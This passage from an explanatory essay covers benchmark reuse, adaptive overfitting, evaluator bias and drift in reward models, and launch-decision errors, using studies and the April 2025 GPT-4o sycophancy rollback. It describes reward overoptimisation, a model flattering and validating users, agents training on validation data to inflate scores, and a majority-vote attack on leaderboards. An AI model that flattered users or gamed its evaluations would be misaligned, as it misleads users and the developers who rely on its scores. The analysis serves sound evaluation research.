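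All of these loops selected instructions without changing the model's weights. Billions of weights can store far more of the quirks of 16 particular questions than a short instruction can. A loop that trains the model between rounds could therefore carry more of its chance gains on those questions into later rounds, but the experiments don't test this.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Statisticians have a standard guarantee for testing many models on one set of questions. For k models and n independently drawn questions, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance of any score being wrong by more than ε is at most

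2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models, k, because k only multiplies the exponential. With 4,000 questions, there is a 95 percent probability that all 1,000 scores are within 3.6 points of the truth.

The guarantee assumes that someone fixed the models without reference to the questions. Once a developer uses one score to decide what to try next, the next model depends on the questions, and the inequality no longer applies to it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the error can then become. They describe an attack on a competition in which entrants submit yes-or-no answers and learn only their overall score:

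1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50 percent.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Each kept set scores slightly above its true accuracy by luck, and the majority vote combines these small gains. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the majority vote should score about 61 percent, although its true accuracy is 50 percent. That error is three times the bound from Hoeffding's inequality for models fixed in advance. The best single submission would score only about 52.6 percent. For k submissions and n questions, the error from picking the best grows roughly with √(log k / n), while the error from combining them grows with √(k/n).

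A developer who merges several checkpoints because each did well on the same questions is doing something loosely similar to the attack. But the developer has far fewer checkpoints than the attack has random submissions, and the checkpoints' answers are much less independent.

The attack needs only one adaptive step, since the entrant chooses all but the last submission in advance. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, worked out how large a single sample must be to answer m questions about a population accurately. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, the sample has to grow only with log m. If later questions depend on earlier answers and the analyst receives plain averages, the sample may have to grow in proportion to m, which is no better than collecting a new sample for every question.

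Adding random noise to each answer reduces the requirement to roughly √m. The noise hides the contribution of any single item, so an analyst can learn about the population but very little about the sample itself. Low noise is therefore not always an advantage on a reused test set, because exact scores reveal the most about which questions are in it.

### Reporting only new records

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. It publishes a new submission's score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the submission beats the best so far by more than that margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best score, and the entrant learns only that the submission did not beat it by enough.

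The Ladder works because it limits how many histories of scores an entrant can see. Hoeffding's inequality fails for a model that depends on past scores, but it still holds for all the models that could follow from any history, provided the calculation counts every one of them. With exact scores, there are too many histories for the result to be useful. With the Ladder, a history consists only of when the best reported score changed and its new value, and a score between 0 and 1 can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times.

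The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far. With k submissions and n test questions, it limits the error of that score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant uses. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness. No method can do better than about √(log k / n). With 10,000 questions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these three error bounds are 4.6, 2.5 and 1.0 percentage points.

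The Ladder also weakens the voting attack. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so only about seven of 1,000 random submissions set one, and a vote among seven barely beats chance. In a second test, Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the rankings of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The Ladder would therefore not have disrupted the competition, but the test does not show that it reduces overfitting, because there was hardly any on the original leaderboard.

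Replacing the incumbent only when a candidate beats it resembles the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's algorithm. They suggest that this may be why reusing test data often does so little harm, since analysts who use the data only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder. The loops in Hu and Tang's study used this rule with a margin of zero, so a lead of one question in 16 was enough to replace the incumbent.

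### When there is more than one kind of best

That protection depends on having a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study benchmarks that score models on several criteria and let users choose the weights. For example, three models might have error rates of 10 and 90 percent on two tasks, 40 and 40 percent, and 90 and 10 percent. The second model is best under equal weights, but each of the others wins when only its stronger task counts. All three are therefore worth reporting, and each report reveals some information about the test questions.

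In the worst case, the amount of data needed for safe reuse provably depends on the number of criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set has to grow with √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Between these two cases, the required test set size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Publishing only which model is approximately best, without scores, does not avoid the √k requirement.

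The flexible weighting matters as much as the number of criteria. If users may only compare models on one criterion at a time, the √k requirement applies only once there are about as many criteria as submissions. If a developer fixes one weighted average in advance, there is only a single ranking. A team that weights mathematics heavily in one round and safety in the next is closer to the difficult case, though it usually has dozens of candidates rather than thousands.

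Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real benchmarks. They took two language models and built thousands of routers, each a random rule for choosing which model answers a given prompt. They used the feedback to pick good routers and combined them by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt did. In one version, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on all of them. In the other, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. A false winner is a combined router that beats all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

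| Benchmark | False winners, feedback on each task | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 95% | 49% |

Each rate comes from 250 trials, with 2,048 submissions per trial on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. No combined router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. Requiring a clear margin reduced false winners, but less when feedback covered each task. With a half-point margin on HELM Capabilities, the rate fell to 67 percent with feedback on each task and to 8 percent with overall records only.

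These results come from deliberate attacks, which used routers designed to accumulate chance gains in score and made far more submissions than a checkpoint team does. They show that reporting only new records is not a complete defence, even with a single overall score. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

### Why ordinary reuse seems to do little harm

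Evidence from ordinary development is much more reassuring. An analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions found little overfitting to the public test set, although Dwork and colleagues had earlier reported that it was frequent. When other researchers built new test sets for two image benchmarks, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet. But the models' ranking hardly changed, which suggests that most of the drop came from differences in the new images rather than from years of reuse.

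Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested one explanation, which is that successful training methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. If a model depends on the test questions only through one of M possible messages, then with probability 1 − δ its score is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the truth. This is Hoeffding's inequality again, counted over messages instead of models.

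The formula applies directly to checkpoint selection. In a round with four candidates, the developer keeps one of them or the incumbent, which makes five possible outcomes. Twenty rounds therefore have 5²⁰ possible sequences of outcomes, about 95 trillion. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives a maximum error of 1.9 points with 50,000 questions, 6.0 points with 5,000 and 26 points with 256. With 16 questions, it gives no useful limit. Hu and Tang's loops with 256 questions ended with a gap of 1 to 5 points, far below the 26-point maximum.

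The calculation holds only if nobody uses the selection questions for anything except these choices. A developer who reads the questions a checkpoint failed and trains on similar ones gets much more information from the test set than the choices alone provide.

Bertran and colleagues had agents built on the Claude Opus model develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, covering tables, images, text and reward models. An exploring agent saw its validation score after each of up to several hundred attempts at a task. Whenever it set a new record, another agent summarised its method in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from only that summary and the training data. It came within 5 percent of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. With an empty summary, it did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the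 improvement depended on the information in the summary.

They also reran the search, showing the explorer only whether each attempt beat the record. Held-out performance was as good as before or slightly better on all eight datasets. The exact scores apparently added little, because most useful choices made a large enough difference to show up as a win or loss.

To check that the method could detect overfitting, the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added errors to its labels. Many agents then trained on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result, and none of those 38 could be reproduced from a 128-token summary. Only 6 of the other 64 could not be reproduced from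 such a summary. Whether an agent overfitted thus depended heavily on what it could see and what it had been told to do.

Larger validation sets probably explain much of the difference from Hu and Tang's results. Most of the sets here had between 5,000 and 50,000 items, while theirs had 16 to 256. With 5,000 questions and four candidates, the winner's curse is about 0.02 points per round under the earlier assumptions of 15 percent disagreement and a 7-point spread in quality.

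Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking the textbook rule against tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, in each search. They compared the settings that did best on a validation set with those that did best on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated test accuracy for every type of model, on average by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches the inflation was zero, almost always because both methods chose the same settings.

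All the models gained by similar amounts, so the inflation was almost a constant offset. The ranking of the eight model types stayed the same on three benchmarks, and one pair of neighbours swapped places on each of the other two. The models tuned in the two ways did about equally well on a separately collected set of CIFAR-10 images, so the chosen model was no worse even though its reported score was too high.

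Fregonara and colleagues studied only one search at a time. Random search ignores earlier scores when it picks the next settings, so it cannot build on a lucky score the way a loop that develops each winner further can. They also note that they did not measure the inflation that accumulates when many groups reuse a test set for years.

All of these studies used held-out data to check whether progress on the same task was real, so they expose ε_D but not B, and they don't show what happens when an evaluation measures the wrong thing. For example, a loop in Hu and Tang's study produced an instruction telling the model which of TREC's label codes to use for which kind of question. That instruction should also help on held-out TREC questions, which use the same codes, but it would be little use to a developer who wanted the model to understand questions better.

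A bias towards long or agreeable answers would easily pass Bertran and colleagues' test. The instruction "Write longer answers and agree with the user" fits into 32 tokens, and a fresh agent could use it to reproduce the higher score without seeing the selection set.

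## What if the evaluator changes between rounds?

Developers often change part of an evaluation while keeping the rest, for example by switching to a newer AI judge, hiring different raters, or retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons. Each change replaces one set of errors with another. While one version of the evaluator is in use, its errors act like bias because every round repeats them. Over many versions, the errors may cancel, as noise does. How much error accumulates depends on how long each error lasts compared with how fast the model changes.

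### Errors that last for several rounds

Suppose each judge version serves m rounds and misjudges the value of longer answers by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. In T rounds the developer uses T/m versions. Each version pushes the model the same way m times, so it contributes m²s² to the variance of the total error. Together they contribute

(T/m) · m²s² = m · Ts²

which is m times as much as errors drawn fresh each round.

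Errors can also fade gradually, for example if a company replaces a few of its raters at a time. If errors in neighbouring rounds have a correlation of r, errors two rounds apart a correlation of r², and so on, the long-run variance is

Ts² · (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = Ts² · (1 + r)/(1 − r)

A correlation of r = 0.5 triples the variance, and r = 0.9 multiplies it by 19, the same as keeping each judge version for 19 rounds. As r approaches 1, the factor grows without limit and the error becomes a fixed bias.

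The next table is for the flat direction again, where nothing pulls the model back. Each figure is the typical distance the errors have moved the model, with noise of 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Rounds | Fresh errors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 | Error never changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 8.57 | 10.00 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 3.46 | 8.61 | 24.5 | 40.0 |

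Over ten rounds, an evaluation error with a correlation of 0.99 from one round to the next accumulates almost as much as a permanent error, so a team that runs only ten rounds can treat the two as the same.

Lasting errors also weaken the case for a noisy but unbiased signal. On the bowl-shaped loss, the noisy signal B gave a lower long-run loss than the precise, biased signal A at step sizes below about 0.078. If B's errors have a correlation of 0.9 between rounds, its long-run variance is multiplied by

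(1 + (1 − γ)r) / (1 − (1 − γ)r)

where γ is the step size. At a step size of 0.01, B's loss rises from 0.0025 to 0.044, which is more than twice A's loss of 0.020. B now wins only at step sizes below about 0.0044. The multiplier is smaller than 19 because the pull of the bowl gradually undoes old errors.

### When lasting errors shift the average

In these examples, the errors make the model's position more variable but don't affect its average. They do affect the average if judge versions differ in how strongly they react to a trait as well as in what they prefer.

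Suppose the true slope of the loss at position x is x, so the best position is 0, and the developer alternates between two judge versions. The first estimates the slope as 1.5x − 1 and the second as 0.5x + 1. These estimates average to x, the true slope. If the developer used only the first version, the model would settle at 0.67, and with only the second it would settle at −2.

If the developer picks a version of the evaluator at random each round, the model's long-run average position is 0. If each version stays in use for 20 rounds on average, the long-run average is −0.042 at a step size of 0.01, −0.079 at 0.02 and −0.27 at 0.1. The average shifts because the model has time to move towards each version's resting point, and the second version's resting point is further away. If versions last much longer, the average approaches −0.67, halfway between the two resting points.

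Huo, Chen and Xie (2022), in *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, proved a general result of this kind. They studied Markovian data, meaning that each reading depends on the one before it but not otherwise on earlier ones. For updates that are linear in the model's position, as in the example, the long-run average is off by

step size × a constant + smaller terms

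The constant is zero if the readings are independent. In a broad class of cases, its limit is proportional to r/(1 − r), where r measures how slowly the data's dependence on past values fades. That factor is 1 at r = 0.5 and 9 at r = 0.9.

Averaging the model's positions over many steps removes the scatter but leaves this shift. Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a different remedy based on the formula, runs the method at two step sizes, one double the other, and subtracts the larger step's average from twice the smaller step's average. In the two-version example, that gives 2 × (−0.042) − (−0.079), or about −0.005. Using only every tenth reading would also cut the shift tenfold but would need ten times as much data, so it has much the same effect as a smaller step.

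They then tested the theory on a regression problem with two inputs, running stochastic gradient descent for 100 million steps at three step sizes. Each pair of inputs depended on the previous pair. In one version, the noise in the outcome was independent of everything else, and the error of the averaged estimate went to zero despite the correlated inputs. In the other version, the noise was +1 when the inputs summed to a positive number and −1 when they summed to a negative one, and the error levelled off at a value proportional to the step size. They measured this error relative to the best fit to the noisy data, so it is in addition to any distortion in that fit.

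Correlated inputs therefore caused harm only when the noise depended on them. By analogy, a developer might collect coding questions one week and requests for letters the next without shifting the model on average, as long as the judge's errors don't depend on the kind of question. A judge that overrates long answers to coding questions and underrates long letters would break that condition, even if the two errors cancel over a year.

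### Memory and curvature together

Real losses are rarely perfect bowls. Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize*, extended the analysis to updates that are not linear in the model's position. They showed that the long-run shift is approximately

γ(b_m + b_n + b_c)

The term b_m comes from memory in the data, and b_n comes from nonlinearity. The third term, b_c, comes from the two acting together and is zero if either is absent.

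The interaction can be by far the largest of the three terms. Suppose that near the best point the true slope is x + x²/2, which is steeper to the right of zero than to the left, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Random errors carry the model further on the shallow side, so its average position is slightly negative. For small steps, the average is −γ/4 with independent noise and −19γ/4 with a correlation of 0.9. Of that −19γ/4, nonlinearity alone contributes −γ/4 and the interaction contributes −18γ/4. The memory term is zero here because the noise doesn't depend on the model's position.

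All of these shifts level off instead of growing with the number of steps. The error from a permanent bias also levels off on a bowl-shaped objective, but these shifts, unlike that error, vanish as the step size shrinks. The proofs assume that the average update always pulls the model back towards a single point, so they don't cover flat directions, where there is no such pull.

The model may also influence which errors come next, for instance if a developer samples test prompts from conversations with the current checkpoint. Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, allow for this and still find a shift proportional to the step size, provided the average update changes smoothly. If it has a kink, as it might when a judge penalises answers only beyond a certain length, the shift is generally proportional to the square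 root of the step size, which is 0.1 for a step size of 0.01. Without the stable resting point, their proof would give a bound that grows exponentially with the number of steps. That bound would be too loose to be useful, but the error itself might grow more slowly.

A team choosing among checkpoints usually makes large changes and has few rounds per judge version. This puts it at the unfavourable end of these results, where the model can adapt to each judge version before it is replaced.

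### Errors with a history

The source of the data also determines what a developer has to know to work out the bias. In *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR*, the past affects the bias only through the current position if the method draws fresh samples at every step, but the bias depends on the whole history if the method reuses earlier data.

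The paper applies its analysis to a standard control problem, in which a program learns to steer a system whose workings it doesn't know. One method estimates those workings from all the data so far, so an unlucky early measurement affects many later steps. The other method runs fresh trials of the current controller each time, so its bias depends only on that controller, although its noise is harder to bound.

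A reward model trained on comparisons among earlier checkpoints belongs with the first method. Two teams with the same current checkpoints and procedures could have reward models with different errors because their earlier checkpoints differed. Reusing a fixed test set also makes the evaluation's errors depend on a team's earlier choices.

The theorem still allows reuse, provided that the bias fades on average as data accumulate. If the bias at step i shrinks like 1/i^β and the step size like 1/i^κ, the theorem requires κ to be between ½ and 1, and β + κ to be greater than 1 so that the total push from bias stays finite. For example, if the bias is 1/√i and the step size is 0.1/i^0.75, the bias can move the model by at most about 0.46 in total, no matter how many steps follow. A constant bias with the same step sizes has no such limit. Collecting more comparisons can make a reward model's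 sampling errors fade in this way, but it won't make a preference that the raters share fade.

### Does refitting the evaluator stop the drift?

Developers who train on a reward model often retrain it as the language model changes, using new comparisons of the latest answers. Gao and colleagues worked out in 2022 what this should achieve. For reinforcement learning, in which the language model learns by trial and error from the reward model's scores, they found that true reward followed

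R = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Suppose the developer covers the same total distance in k stages of d/k each, refitting the reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k · (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Refitting therefore adds βd log k to the true reward. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, true reward is 4.2 with one reward model, 6.0 with two, 7.7 with four and 9.4 with eight, so each doubling adds about 1.7 points.

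The α term doesn't change. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the effect of independent error in the score, which removes a share of every gain however recently the developer fitted the reward model. They attribute the β term mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and new comparisons can cover those answers. They warn that the prediction can hold only up to some number of refits, since the formula must fail over very short distances. With more than ten stages in this example, the formula would give a bonus instead of a penalty.

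Refitting also can't remove a bias in the labels. In the agreeableness example, suppose the developer refits the runaway score every round to raters who notice the harm agreeableness does but still give the bonus. The refitted scores then act like the self-limiting score, so agreeableness settles near 10 and the unlimited decline becomes a fixed loss. If the raters didn't give the bonus, agreeableness would return to about zero.

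How often the developer refits the score also matters. If the developer refits it to the biased raters only every 20 rounds, average agreeableness first climbs to 14.6, where the loss exceeds ten points. The new score then penalises agreeableness, and the average falls to about 6 before rising again. It keeps swinging around 10 without settling.

### Four rounds of retrained reward models

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested refitting directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, but here a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the humans. In each round, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, with 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others. They then trained a language model with 410 million parameters to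 score well on the smaller reward model. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every setup except one, which had four. The large reward model also scored the results, on 2,000 instructions not used in training.

The gap between the small model's scores and the large model's narrowed from round to round. In the first round, true reward collapsed to below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, true reward stayed positive at such distances in the setups that restarted from the original language model. However, gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every setup.

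Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. That setup had four times as many labels by the last round, so part of its advantage may come from the extra labels. But two other setups kept the number of labels constant, either by using only the newest comparisons or by sampling from all rounds, and both also did much better than a single round. This suggests that covering the language model's current answers helps even without more labels. Averaging the successive reward models, or their scores, gave no clear further benefit with the smaller reward models.

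The choice of starting point mattered at least as much. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most robust option, although it discarded whatever the model had learned in earlier rounds. When each round instead continued from the previous round's language model, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Prolonged training had made its answers less varied, which limited how much a better reward model could improve it. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest model improved results on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

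These results fit the idea that inheritance makes errors accumulate. Switching to a better evaluator corrected later choices, but it often failed to repair a model that had already absorbed the old evaluator's errors.

These runs are not a close test of the log k formula. The formula assumes that distance adds up from one round to the next, which it doesn't in the restarted runs. The continued runs trained fully in each round rather than covering a quarter of a fixed distance. The models are small by current standards, and four rounds are too few to show whether the remaining error would eventually disappear. Because the same large model supplied the labels and measured success, the experiment could not detect a bias in the labels.

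### When a launch changes the users

Even a perfectly refitted evaluator can drift if the models it scores change the people or data it learns from. Users who spend months with a chatbot that writes long answers may come to expect them and rate short ones lower. The next round of ratings would then favour length more than the first did.

Perdomo and colleagues named this kind of loop performative prediction in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a cycle in which a developer optimises a model, then the model's deployment shifts the data. For example, a navigation app may recommend the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

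Repeated retraining on the new data converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model. Hardt (2026) states the usual condition in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*: the loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and the data's sensitivity to the model's parameters must be small relative to the curvature of the loss. Each retraining then changes the model less than the one before, and the model approaches a performatively stable point, where retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

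A simple case shows how this works. A video platform shows videos more prominently if it expects people to watch them for longer. Suppose a video's average watch time is q + wp, where q reflects its quality, p is the platform's prediction and w is the strength of the feedback. Retraining sets the next prediction to the watch time just observed:

pₜ₊₁ = q + wpₜ

If w is between −1 and 1, predictions settle at q/(1 − w). If w is 1 or more, they grow without limit.

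A stable result can still be wrong. Suppose video A has a quality of 10 minutes and no feedback, while video B has a quality of 6 minutes and a feedback of 0.5. The prediction for A stays at 10. The prediction for B goes from 6 to 9 to 10.5 and settles at 12, so the platform ends up ranking the worse video higher. Checking predictions against watch times wouldn't reveal this error, because B's viewers do watch for 12 minutes.

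Hardt is more optimistic about rankings. If the feedback is equally strong for every item, it inflates all predictions by the same factor and preserves their order, like a bias that shrinks or stretches every gap equally. Penalizing large predictions, or rescaling all predictions after each round, then makes retraining settle on the right order even when w is far above 1. In Hardt's example, display ranking accounts for 90 percent of clicks and quality for 10 percent, yet repeated retraining still ends up ranking by quality. In the simple linear version, removing nine-tenths of the starting error takes about 22 rounds. But unequal feedback works like differential bias, and Hardt's equations for it allow the reversal between videos A and B.

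In principle, two retrainings are enough to measure the strength of the feedback, w. B's prediction rose by 3 minutes and then by 1.5, so w = 1.5/3 = 0.5. Subtracting half the first prediction from the second gives the true quality, 9 − 3 = 6. This works only if the averages are accurate and neither quality nor feedback changes over time. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) also treats estimating the strength of such feedback as a key step towards valid confidence regions.

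Missing data make the problem harder. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining may no longer be guaranteed to settle if a developer sees outcomes only for the cases the model accepted. A company that collects ratings only for the checkpoints it launches has a similar gap, since it never learns how users would have adapted to the ones it rejected. The users who remain may also differ from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the worst case, in which existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

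### Language models that learn from their own output

Language models change their future training data more directly, because developers train new models partly on text that earlier ones generated. Hardt analyses an idealised version with unlimited data. If a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, high-quality text, then after t rounds the model's distance from the distribution of the fresh text is λᵗ times its starting value. Nine-tenths of that distance disappears in about 22 rounds if 10 percent of the text is fresh, and in four rounds if 50 percent is.

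Keeping all the old data makes this much slower. If every round adds the same amounts to a growing pool, the distance shrinks roughly like t^(−f), where f is the fresh share of each addition. Removing nine-tenths of the distance then takes roughly a hundred rounds if 50 percent of the added text is fresh, and ten billion if 10 percent is. Wolf and colleagues found that keeping all the data helped, but in their study the correct labeller had marked every comparison, old and new. The old data in Hardt's pool include text with the earlier models' errors.

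These results assume that nobody selects among the model's outputs. Suppose 20 percent of the fresh text is agreeable and the model starts at the same level. Each training set is 10 percent fresh text and 90 percent model output, but a biased judge keeps agreeable outputs at twice the rate of others. If p is the current agreeable share, the next one is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 2p/(1 + p)

The share rises to 75 percent after five rounds and settles at 84 percent. It settles at 37 percent if half the text is fresh, and approaches 100 percent if none is.

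## Has this happened in real launch decisions?

Real launches provide clear evidence that a precise but biased score can favour the wrong model in a single decision. The evidence on repeated launches is weaker, and most of it comes from websites and a streaming service, not AI developers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

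Before the launch, the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those that could block a launch tested for sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began rolling back to an earlier version, which took about a day.

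Noise probably doesn't explain the good trial result. OpenAI said only that "a small number" of users took part, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even one in a thousand would have been half a million people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published earlier that week, blamed a focus on short-term feedback that didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A larger trial of the same length would have had the same bias.

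*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate models with slightly different training recipes, and the company gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. One candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

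The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, the user metrics outweighed it.

### Changes that were harmless alone

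OpenAI's account also suggests that the errors of separate decisions may not simply add up. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy when combined with the others. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

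An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward signal takes away 1 point for each unit of agreeableness, and each of three new signals adds 0.4. With one new signal the total is −0.6, and with two it is −0.2, so training still keeps agreeableness down. With all three the total is +0.2, and training pushes agreeableness up. A team that tested each signal alone would see no rise in agreeableness, and if it added up those results, it would predict no rise from all three together.

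OpenAI also tested the combined model, so testing the changes separately doesn't explain the launch. An evaluation that measured the harm would have revealed it in that test. The failure required both an interaction between the changes and a score that didn't reflect its effect.

### Going back one version

Returning to the previous version did not remove the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. As in the three-score example, the model had inherited a harmful trait along with real improvements.

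Altman's remark suggests that the drift had lasted for at least two updates, but it is only an impression. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account includes no sycophancy scores for any of them. Sycophancy could have risen steadily across the five, or it could have jumped in the last two. Running the same sycophancy test on all five versions would show which happened.

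The case is also weak evidence about selection. OpenAI used the thumbs-up ratings as a training reward, so training had probably made the candidates more agreeable before anyone chose among them. HH won the user trial, but no published figures show how agreeable the losing candidates were. If they were nearly as sycophantic, choosing another would have made little difference.

Later events suggest that complaints and new tests helped correct the model's sycophancy. Users complained at once, and OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. But OpenAI still had an incentive to increase usage. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the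 year. Whether models drift over repeated launches may therefore depend on whether complaints and new tests lead to corrections faster than selection on usage metrics makes the models more sycophantic.

### Many launches: errors from noise

Internet companies have made far more launch decisions than AI developers. Netflix alone runs thousands of A/B tests a year. A company that launches the winners of its tests often wants to know its total gain, and the obvious way to estimate it is to add up the measured gains. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) addressed the bias in such totals at Airbnb.

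The bias comes from noise. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes that all have no effect, and launches those that score more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. About 25 will pass by luck, with an average measured gain of 2.3 standard errors each. The company will record a total gain of about 58 standard errors, but the true total is zero. This error accumulates with each launch in the company's estimate of its progress, but it doesn't make the product worse.

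Such an estimate can still lead to bad decisions. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, shows that adding up standard estimates can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved, and so distort how a company divides resources among its groups. The paper proposes shrinking each estimate towards the value expected from earlier experience. This removes the problem if the company's beliefs about the spread of true effects are correct.

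Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, took a different approach at Netflix. They split the users in each test into groups, chose the winner using all but one group, and measured the winner's gain on the group left out, much as Hu and Tang did with test questions. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The method slightly understates the gain, because choosing with fewer users leads to slightly worse choices.

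The difference can be large even in very big tests. In the standard settings of their simulations, each version of the product has a million users, but the changes have tiny effects. Their formulas put the plain total at twice the true gain, and the total from ten-way splitting about 3.5 percent below the true gain. Running more tests makes the company more confident in the wrong number without shrinking the overstatement, just as extra comparisons do with a biased AI judge.

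A stricter launch rule would let through fewer changes that did well only by chance, but it can also reduce the total gain. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) estimated the spread of true effects in one testing programme and calculated which launch rule would bring the largest total gain. The best threshold for the p-value (the chance of a result at least as good as the one observed if the change did nothing) was closer to 0.5 than to the usual 0.05. In a simulated example, using 0.05 lost nearly 80 percent of the possible gain.

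That advice depends on two conditions that may not hold for AI checkpoints. The first is that good changes are about as common as bad ones, but most of the late rewrites in Hu and Tang's loops were harmful. The second is that the metric measures what the company wants. If the metric has a differential bias, a looser threshold lets through more of the changes that the bias favours.

### Many launches: errors from bias

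Google's search advertising is the clearest example of a precise metric that misses a delayed harm. Showing more ads can raise revenue during a short test, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, and this takes longer than most tests last. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured the delayed effect.

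One group of users received a change, usually for about three months, while a comparison group did not. Both groups then received the same version of search, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked on ads had to come from what they had seen before.

This design gives no result until the end, so the researchers added another group that also received the change. They drew its members afresh each day from a large pool of people who normally saw the old version. On any given day, the long-term group and the fresh group saw the same ads, so a difference between them showed how much the long-term group had learned.

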